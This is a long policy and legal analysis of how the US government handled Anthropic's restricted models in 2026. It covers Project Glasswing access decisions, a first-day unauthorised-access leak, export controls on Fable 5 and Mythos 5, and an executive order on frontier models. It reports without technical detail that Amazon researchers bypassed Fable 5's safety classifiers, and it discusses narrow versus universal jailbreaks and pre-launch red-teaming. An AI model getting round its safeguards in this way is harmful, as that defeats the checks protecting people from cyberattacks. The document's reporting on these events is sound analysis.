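The pressure this creates depends on the sales at stake. Anthropic's two-year Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, less than 1 per cent of its annualised revenue in February. The secondary boycott threatened far more sales because it would have made every military contractor choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon, but it had no legal basis. The lawful part of the exclusion was therefore a weak threat to Anthropic, though it could be a severe one to a company that depends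 on defence contracts.

When the government excludes a company, it also loses access to that company's product. The Pentagon could accept this because it had other suppliers. By 1 May it had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems. The loss would be much harder to accept for a restricted model that only one developer has, and within weeks of the designation several agencies were seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos.

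An order under the Defense Production Act would have kept Claude in service. Anthropic would still have been paid and would not have been officially labeled a danger, and its fight with the government would have been over the usage policy, the filters and the training. But if a resentful supplier might tamper with the next version of its model, as Michael's argument assumes, forcing it to build that version is a poor remedy.

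After the September ruling, excluding an AI company is also safer for the government in court than compelling it. The D.C. Circuit asked only whether Hegseth's determination was reasonable, and it let him act first and hear from the company afterwards. Nobody has yet tested in court an order that forces an AI developer to change its terms. Threatening both exclusion and compulsion carries a legal risk, since Judge Lin treated the earlier threat to use the Defense Production Act as evidence that officials did not really regard Anthropic as an enemy.

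Henderson warned that a contractor in Anthropic's position must now "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". If a company can't afford to lose its military business, the government could use the threat of designation to get the same terms as it would through an order under the Defense Production Act, without having to show that the Act allows it to impose them.

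## Claude Mythos Preview: who was let in, and who decided

On 7 April 2026, five weeks after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that much of the same government soon wanted. Anthropic said it would not release the model to the public until it had safeguards for its most dangerous abilities. In tests the model had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). It had also linked several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, into an attack that gives a hacker full control of the machine. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities, said the company had never formally planned a general release. Before the launch, it had let a smaller group try the model, and their feedback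 persuaded it to keep the launch limited.

### The terms of Project Glasswing

Anthropic named 11 outside partners. Seven were large technology companies (Apple, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Cisco, Broadcom and Amazon's cloud division), and two were security firms, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. The others were JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software. Partners were to use the model for defensive work, mainly searching their own code and open-source software for flaws. Anthropic promised to share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

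Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* gives the price as $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, enough for 800 billion output tokens at that price, and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. With subsidies that large, it was harder to get an invitation than to pay for the model. Partners reached the model through Anthropic's own service or the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so they didn't need a copy of the weights, and Anthropic could cut off any of them.

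Press reports disagree about how many organisations got in, mostly because they count different things.

| Figure | When | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About 40 | April | The unnamed organisations, by Anthropic's count. Several news reports use it for the whole list. |
| About 50 | April and May | All the initial partners, named and unnamed |
| About 70 | Late April | Organisations that Anthropic wanted to add |
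| About 120 | Late April | The total if it had added them |
| About 150 | 2 June | Organisations that Anthropic did add |
| About 200 | 2 June | The resulting total |

Anthropic's own figures are consistent, since 11 named partners and just over 40 others make "roughly 50". Some reports count 12 named partners because Anthropic included itself in the list.

### How US agencies got in

Before the launch, Anthropic briefed senior officials on what the model could do, including staff at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. The Miami Herald's *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI* attributes this account to an unnamed company official. On launch day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell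 met Wall Street leaders in Washington and urged them to use the model on their own systems. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank on Anthropic's public list.

Semafor's *US Treasury seeks access to Anthropic's Mythos model* reported that the Treasury also wanted the model for itself, to look for flaws in its own software. On 14 April Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer at the White House budget office, emailed technology chiefs at the Departments of Defense, Treasury, Commerce, Homeland Security, Justice and State, among others. He said his office was setting up protections so that they could begin using Mythos, and referred to "potentially releasing a modified version of the model". The email gave no date for access and didn't promise it to any department. It is good evidence that departments were asking for the model and that the White House wanted to handle their requests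 centrally, but it does not show that any of them had it.

There is less evidence about the Energy Department. An unnamed administration official told Axios that the department wanted Anthropic's tools because it worried about a Chinese attack on the power grid. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* adds that the Energy Department and the Treasury could use the model to find where companies and local governments were vulnerable. That explains why the Energy Department would want access, but doesn't show that it asked for it.

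Amodei discussed government use of the model with Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, on 17 April. The White House called the meeting "productive and constructive", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026).

By then the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects classified networks, apparently had the model. Two sources told Axios' *Scoop* that the agency was using it, and one said other parts of the Defense Department were too. Unnamed officials later described the NSA testing the model on Microsoft software, according to eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools endangered national security.

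Neither the NSA nor Anthropic confirmed any of this at the time. The best evidence on the record came on 11 June from Senator Mark Warner, who told a hearing that the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had described the model breaking into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The remark is second-hand and may overstate what happened. Capacity reported that a source had told the Associated Press that Mythos found certain flaws within hours but had not necessarily exploited them in that time. British use was easier to verify because AISI published its own test results.

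Anthropic briefed CISA before the launch, but the agency had to wait for access. Two sources told Axios that it still had none on 21 April, when banks and power companies were looking to it for advice on AI-assisted attacks. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, and its acting director had told Congress that its resources were "more limited than I would like", but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) could not establish whether turmoil at the agency had slowed it down. CISA received full access only in June, about two months after the launch, according to two unnamed people in Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). Even then, the White House's cyber office had given it no clear parameters for using the model.

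The order in which agencies got access is hard to explain by need alone. An agency that can use the model to attack as well as defend had it within two weeks of the launch, while the agency responsible for helping civilian defenders was among the last to get it.

### The objection to a longer list

In late April Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos Preview. Lowenkron and Anderson, in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*, cite an anonymous administration official who said on 29 April that the White House had told the company it disagreed with the plan. The Wall Street Journal had reported earlier that day that officials objected because they feared misuse and worried that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to serve more users without affecting the government's own use of the model.

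The two reasons lead to different kinds of decision. Officials worried about misuse can judge each applicant separately, and a water company with good security should pass. Its security makes no difference if the worry is capacity, because any new user takes computing time that someone else could have had. If Anthropic had 150 units of computing power and each of its 50 partners wanted 2, it could serve them all and have 50 units left. With 70 more partners wanting the same amount, demand would rise to 240 units. The NSA and the water company would then be competing for the same machines, and the average user would get less than two-thirds of what it wanted.

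The capacity argument also gave the government a conflict of interest, because it was the only customer that could keep its own service fast by objecting to new ones. It would have been less drastic for an agency to pay for reserved capacity, or for Anthropic to admit the 70 with a limit on how much each could use. A rated order under the Defense Production Act would have put the agency's work first and left Anthropic free to sell the remaining capacity to anyone. But an informal objection avoided the embarrassment of compelling supply from a company that the Pentagon still officially considered a risk.

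Officials and Anthropic disagree about whether the company was short of computing power, and neither side has published figures. David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, and other officials believed that Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors. New deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom would take time to help, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*. Anthropic replied on the record that "Compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional users with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

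The officials' worry was plausible, because each user could need a lot of computing power. Partners were scanning whole codebases, and Anthropic was running the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects it had chosen. But five weeks later Anthropic added about 150 organisations, more than twice the number the White House had opposed. Unless a lot of new capacity arrived in May, computing power was probably not a hard limit in April. Anthropic had a commercial reason to deny a shortage, since customers avoid a supplier that can't serve them.

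### An objection without a statute

Reports differ on how strongly the White House objected. The official who spoke to Bloomberg said only that the administration didn't agree with the plan, while other reports described the White House as "rejecting" it or ordering Anthropic to stop. None mentions a statute, a licence requirement or a written order. The blogger thezvi, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, doubted that the White House had any legal say and noted that Anthropic complied anyway.

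Of the available powers, allocation under the Defense Production Act would have come closest to what the White House wanted, because it governs who gets a scarce service. But no official is reported to have invoked it, and the Commerce Department's rules require a written plan first. Export controls could have restricted foreign users but would not have justified denying access to an American hospital. The Commerce Department used export controls against a later model in June, which Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls an unprecedented application of the law.

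Anthropic had reasons to comply without a legal order. It was still fighting the Pentagon in court, and the White House was considering executive action that might ease the dispute. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, argued that Washington can get much of the effect of a licensing law by making cooperation a condition of federal business. When a critic pointed out that exclusion had not made Anthropic give in to the Pentagon, Tillipman answered that other companies had accepted the government's terms, so the leverage was limited but still significant. The April episode supports her, since Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's demands in February but held off on admitting customers when the White House objected.

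Neil Chilson, who had opposed Biden's reporting order in 2024, thought this refusal did little harm but set a worrying precedent. He argued that informal and arbitrary decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favour well-connected companies. A formal order at least gives a rejected applicant something to appeal. A power company among the 70 had no decision to challenge and could not know whether officials distrusted its security or wanted the computing time. The White House could answer that it had to act quickly on a dangerous model, and that an informal objection is easy to drop when circumstances change. An official told the Journal that the administration was balancing innovation and security.

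### The leak on the first day

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained unauthorized access to the model on the day of the announcement. One of them worked for a contractor to Anthropic. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the group guessed the model's online location, partly from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training company.

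The report relied on one unnamed person, but one who supplied screenshots and a live demonstration (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The group had reportedly used the model regularly for two weeks, though not for hacking, and still had access. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments".

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at the software-security firm Contrast Security, thought a leak was bound to happen. He said that even with 40 companies, thousands of people probably had access, and that every addition made a leak more likely. A simple calculation supports him. If each organisation had an independent 1% chance of letting an outsider in during a given period, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39% with 50 organisations, 70% with 120 and 87% with 200. The 1% is only illustrative, and the real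 chance would be lower for careful organisations than for careless ones.

The leak is weaker evidence against a longer customer list than Lindner's argument. It came through Anthropic's own supplier on the first day, when the list was at its shortest, so refusing another 70 organisations would not have prevented it. It does show that restricting the list is not enough if contractors and test systems are poorly protected. The two weeks of undetected or unstopped use are also worrying, because the main advantage of offering a model as a service is that the developer can notice misuse and cut it off. Still, the intruders got access to the model but not its weights, and Anthropic could in principle end that access. Lindner said that China must already have breached the model, but he offered no evidence beyond the forum group's success.

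### Why not admit every defender?

Giving a few organisations access to Mythos Preview can protect many others, because millions of organisations run the same operating systems, browsers and cloud services. A patch from one company can protect everyone who installs it. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, and every user who updated received those fixes.

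More users would also find more flaws than anyone could fix. By 22 May, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75. The number patched was low partly because the reports were recent. But according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked the company to send reports more slowly. Large companies had trouble too. ProPublica reported, from a recording, that a Microsoft manager told engineers the model was finding bugs faster than the company could patch them and that staff were in "a mad dash" to catch up.

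That argument is weaker for organisations that can fix their own code. Anthropic reported that businesses using Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable public model, had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, much faster than the open-source work, because most were fixing their own code. Giving access to a utility with its own programmers would not necessarily add to the volunteers' backlog.

The organisations left out also ran software that the first partners had no reason to examine. Anthropic later acknowledged that power, water and healthcare were poorly represented in April. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reported within a week of the launch that security firms for critical infrastructure were largely missing and that some were already asking to join. Lindner, who had warned about adding users, also expected small companies to suffer most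 from AI-assisted attacks.

The value of admission depended on how soon attackers would get a similar model. At the launch, Graham expected other companies to match Mythos Preview within 6 to 18 months. If he was right, a hospital admitted after two months could have lost a third of a six-month head start, or a ninth of an 18-month one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well on several cyber tests well before six months had passed, so the loss was probably closer to a third.

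The best argument for a short list therefore supports a short first stage, in which makers of widely used software get access first and others follow as soon as they can protect their access and fix what they find. It gives little support to a fixed limit on how many get access. Anthropic itself expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to eventually need the most advanced cyber tools.

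### From 50 partners to 200, and a removal

On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, after what it called several weeks of close collaboration with partners, the security industry and the US government. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains the choice by the damage an attack on these organisations could do, and estimates that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The group included power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware organisations, along with many software vendors. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

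Anthropic still chose the organisations, as far as its public account shows, but it no longer had the only say. Shortly after the expansion, the White House asked it to revoke the access of SK Telecom, a large South Korean mobile operator that had invested $100 million in Anthropic in 2023. Anthropic complied immediately, and the government did not threaten export controls at that point, according to unnamed sources in WIRED's *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy* (2026). The reported concern was SK Telecom's alleged ties to China, although WIRED found that the company did not appear to have large operations there. In April the White House had objected to adding organisations. This time it asked Anthropic to remove one it had already vetted and admitted, and computing power does not appear to have been the reason.

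Days later the government imposed export controls on Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, and on a related model, Fable 5. Some reports call both Mythos models "Mythos", which makes it look as if the government had shut down Mythos Preview, the April model. Defense One distinguishes them and reports that CISA had just gained full access to Mythos Preview when the controls on Mythos 5 took effect.

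For later models, Anthropic moved towards letting organisations apply for access. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams can request the model's advanced cyber functions through the company's Cyber Verification Program, and life scientists have a similar route. The model starts at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of Mythos Preview's April price.

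## The export-control letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

In April the White House had objected to new users of Mythos Preview without citing any law. In June the Commerce Department cited two legal provisions, and within hours Anthropic switched off its newest models for all customers worldwide. Most users regained access after 18 days, but Commerce allowed a list of chosen organisations to use the models sooner.

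### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the blocked requests instead. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use it.

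Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that his researchers had found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether Amazon had run the tests on its own initiative, though one source told Politico that the government had asked for its feedback. Amodei argued in several calls with officials that the bypass was narrow. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly told him he was making a bad decision.

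Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter required a licence before Anthropic could export or transfer Fable 5 or Mythos 5 anywhere in the world or to any "foreign person", and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Lutnick set no end date and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night, but its older models kept working.

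Accounts differ on how much notice Anthropic had. A source familiar with the company told Nolan that it had 90 minutes to pull its newest model and had not previously heard of a national security threat. Senior officials told Politico they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The 90 minutes may have started with the formal order, after hours of informal requests. The calls make it hard to believe the letter came without warning.

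Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Amodei took a hands-off role in the talks, which reduced friction, and that his co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick. On 26 June Lutnick allowed named organisations to use Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

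### What changed before the withdrawal

Anthropic trained a new classifier to stop the technique Amazon had reported, and said the classifier blocked it in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic also said that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

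*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick's withdrawal letter also lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic's own list is more specific and includes expanded early access for officials to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Some of this continued earlier arrangements, but the government still had Anthropic's promises of early access and computing capacity when the dispute ended.

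It is less clear whether the government's own defences had improved. An official said on the first day that the model had to stay locked down until the national security apparatus was hardened, perhaps within a few weeks, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The published accounts of the withdrawal letter mention only Anthropic's commitments.

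### An urgent danger or a narrow flaw?

The government had a serious reason to act fast. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from the abilities that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos. If one team could get past them within days of the release, others might too, and a public warning could have encouraged them to try. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and a senior official blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in its response, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). Nolan also cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

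Anthropic responded on the night of the shutdown in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It complained that the letter contained no specifics and that the government had provided only verbal evidence. But Anthropic had also reviewed a demonstration of the technique and a report that it believed was the basis of the order. It said the demonstration had revealed a few minor flaws that were already known.

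Anthropic distinguishes a narrow jailbreak, which gets past safeguards for one task, from a universal one, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic later reported that less capable models could also find the flaws in Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

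These are Anthropic's own tests, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat them. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) also reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, though Spencer Fane is a law firm that represented a company that sued over the order. The evidence therefore favours Anthropic on how much harm this bypass could do. It does not show how much further a skilled attacker could have taken the technique, and officials could not have known that on 12 June either. Their uncertainty was a reasonable ground for a pause of a few days, but a weaker one for an order with no end date.

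The bypass also doesn't explain why the letter covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and was available only to selected partners. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, which may be why the letter included it. They apparently meant the South Korean operator whose access the White House had asked Anthropic to revoke.

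Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), later defended the letter before Congress. According to S&P Global, he said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call." When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. His answer seems to conflict with Anthropic's claim that the centre considered even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong. Both accounts can be true if officials believed that no safeguard was good enough for a model this capable until defenders had prepared.

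Some critics suspected that the administration was continuing its feud with Anthropic. Defense Secretary Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company, while Sacks denied any connection. An official told Axios that no other model on the market was as capable. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its product as "a munition in every press release". Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

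### Why a rule about foreigners stopped service to Americans

In an is-informed letter, BIS tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The bureau doesn't have to issue a public rule or invite comments first, so the requirement takes effect at once and outsiders may never see it. BIS has used such letters to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, including some made by Nvidia. The letter to Anthropic covered foreigners everywhere, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that earlier chip letters concerned specific customers and often preceded broader public restrictions.

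Export rules also apply inside the United States. If a company in Ohio releases controlled technology to a Canadian engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to Canada, because she could take what she has learned home with her. Lawyers call it a deemed export. A "foreign person" is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, or a company incorporated abroad. Taken literally, the letter would have divided Anthropic's users as follows:

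| User | Does Anthropic need a licence? |
|---|---|
| American citizen in Ohio | No |
| Canadian in Ohio with US permanent residence | No |
| Canadian in Ohio on a work visa | Yes, because this is a deemed export |
| American citizen visiting Paris | Probably, because the letter also covers any foreign destination |
| Anthropic's own engineer, an Indian citizen on a work visa | Yes |

Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A user's location would not have identified the Canadian on a work visa, and a single business account can carry requests from thousands of people. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that a customer's internal tools and automated agents can also send prompts to a model without anyone logging in directly. Mistakes could have led to criminal penalties, so Anthropic suspended access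 for everyone. It has since updated its privacy policy to say it may collect citizenship and nationality data, according to Mondaq.

Before the letter, officials had asked Anthropic to fix the model or withdraw it, and the shutdown gave them roughly that. An export rule doesn't directly stop Americans at home from using an American product, but this one did in practice because Anthropic couldn't separate American users from foreign ones. A developer that had already checked its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans. Those checks would be much easier for a restricted model with a few dozen partners than for one open to the public.

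### Is remote use of a model an export?

The answer depends partly on whether Commerce was controlling the model's weights, the dangerous content it can produce, or any access to the running model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers all three possibilities.

Weights are the easiest to fit under export law because they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer sends a prompt, so a control on weights would affect foreign employees who work with them, not ordinary users. Rozenshtein notes that some of those employees might be the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

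Some outputs might also count as exports. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use other controlled items, which arguably includes a reply that helps someone build a hacking tool. That would justify blocking dangerous replies, but a ban on every reply would need evidence that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate the dangerous ones from the rest. The letter also named the models rather than their outputs. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the letter did not identify any controlled item that the models were needed to develop, produce or use.

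The letter seems to have relied on the broadest reading, that any access is an export, which has the least support in Commerce's past practice. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

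Commerce's best reply may be that access gradually gives away the technology through distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model to copy its abilities. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can recover source code from object code, yet the rules exclude object code from deemed exports. By the same logic, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make an ordinary chat with a model a deemed export.

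Anthropic might also have used an exception for widely disseminated software, according to the same essay. That argument looks weaker because Anthropic had given wide access to Fable 5 but had not given anyone the software. It also fits poorly with the claim that giving access releases nothing.

A challenger would probably have had the better argument under the existing rules, but a court might still have hesitated to overrule a national security judgment, as the D.C. Circuit later did in the supply-chain case. Commerce regulated remote access to advanced chips in November by publishing a rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires licences for equipment in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Commerce could therefore control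 the chips by their use without treating each remote session as an export.

### Did Commerce have to publish its reasons?

The letter cited two legal grounds. The first is a regulation that lets BIS notify a company when an export carries an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The second is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

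Neither ground clearly supports the whole order. BIS can use the first privately, but that ground concerns particular countries, so it is a weak basis for a ban that covered a British hospital. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record supports the fear of foreign military-intelligence use, but calls it unprecedented to apply the rule to every foreign person regardless of country.

The second ground is not limited to those countries, but it may require a public process. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). They cited a statutory process of interagency review and public notice that comes before Commerce identifies an emerging technology, and asked whether Commerce had followed it. Commerce could answer that interim controls would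 be of little use in an emergency if it had to consult the public first. The members also asked which tests supported the order, whether rival models had the same capability, and what would persuade Commerce to lift the ban.

Commerce could probably issue the letter without publishing its reasons, but it would have struggled to defend a worldwide ban in court without giving any. Private orders also affect companies that never receive one. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking Mythos?* (2026), Hoefer warns that such decisions can accumulate until they work like a rule, without offering the chance to comment that a public process would.

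### What review could Anthropic seek?

The letter explained how Anthropic could apply for a licence. Licensing might have worked for a few dozen Mythos 5 partners, but it was hardly practical for the public users of Fable 5, whose nationalities Anthropic didn't know. Commerce's regulations also allow appeals to the under secretary who runs BIS, but his superior had signed the letter.

Export-control decisions are harder to challenge in court than most agency decisions. Companies usually sue agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges overturn arbitrary decisions, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts most of Commerce's export-control actions from that law. A company can still argue that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution.

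Anthropic negotiated instead, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, filed a complaint in Washington on 23 June asking a judge to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion said that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the government had exceeded its authority under the export statute and the emergency powers law (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). It dropped the case after access returned, so no judge ruled on whether the letter was lawful.

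Courts may be too slow to help anyway. When Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's measures in March, it took 17 days to get an injunction, almost as long as the export controls lasted.

### Emergency powers and secrecy orders

The government could have used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) instead. Once the President declares a national emergency over a foreign threat, the act lets him block dealings in property in which a foreign national has an interest. The Treasury has used it to bar some cloud services to Russia, so the act may cover remote access better than export rules do.

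But unlike export law, IEEPA has an exception, the Berman Amendment, that bars the President from using it to restrict "informational materials". Legion argued that Fable 5 and its answers qualify. IEEPA also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. An existing emergency order on information technology fits poorly because it is designed for imports and requires officials to identify foreign adversaries. Harvard Law Review considers IEEPA an even shakier basis than the one Commerce used. IEEPA would be better suited to cutting off a named Chinese company than to shutting out every foreigner.

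An invention secrecy order is much narrower. When someone applies for a patent and a defence agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the patent office can withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order could cover a new training method that Anthropic had tried to patent, but it wouldn't cover a model that the company protects as a trade secret. It also restricts only disclosure of the invention, and a model can answer a customer's question without disclosing it.

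Secrecy orders offer protections that Lutnick's letter lacked. They normally expire after a year unless the government renews them, and the invention's owner can appeal and claim compensation. Anthropic and its customers received no right to compensation in June.

### From a ban to a list of chosen users

Lutnick's letter of 26 June exempted organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The annex named more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, and Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time".

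A French engineer could now use Mythos 5 at a listed American bank but not at a bank in Paris. Project Glasswing had about 200 members earlier in June, some abroad. Members left out could presumably still use Mythos Preview, since Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models.

Although the original rule was about foreigners, the annex also determined which American organisations could use Mythos 5. As written, the rule didn't stop a US hospital with only American staff from using the model, so the hospital shouldn't have needed an exemption. But Anthropic had switched the model off for everyone, and it restored access only for what it called "the approved set of providers".

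This gave the government more precise control than a ban. It could admit one power company but not its competitor, and later remove the company it had admitted. It did not have to buy the model or find that it was scarce, a finding the Defense Production Act can require for allocation. Lutnick said he had weighed the risk of the model reaching the wrong hands and found suitable safeguards in place for "certain trusted partners". But neither he nor Anthropic published criteria that an excluded organisation could try to meet.

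Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, yet it became available again four days before Commerce lifted the controls on Fable 5. This shows how much the choice of users mattered. Officials relied on knowing who used Mythos 5, but because Fable 5 was open to anyone, they had to rely on its filters.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June ended the licence requirement, but Commerce kept the right to reimpose it if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter set no criteria for doing so and did not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal. That day Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on which other Glasswing partners, at home and abroad, would get Mythos 5, although it no longer needed a licence to serve them.

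## Executive Order 14409 and the White House's say over customers

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter stopped Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order asked developers to show the government their most capable models early and gave officials a part in choosing each model's first users. It relied on developers' cooperation and disclaimed any mandatory licence. By the end of June, OpenAI had delayed a public launch at the government's request, and critics on the left and right were calling the arrangement licensing in all but name.

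### What the order asks of developers

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to produce a framework and a classified benchmark of cyber capability, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order leaves "such a determination" to the Director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of CISA. Grammatically, the quoted phrase refers to the threshold, but it most naturally extends to decisions on individual models. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company could learn that its model is covered without learning which ability put it over the threshold.

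The NSA decides whether a model needs special handling. It is a sensible judge because it knows more about breaking into networks than any civilian agency, but it may also want the same model for its own operations. It had reportedly been running Mythos Preview since April, and on 5 June Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service.

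Under the framework, a developer can do any of the following:

- Ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered.
- Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
- "Collaborate" with the government to select the trusted partners that get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

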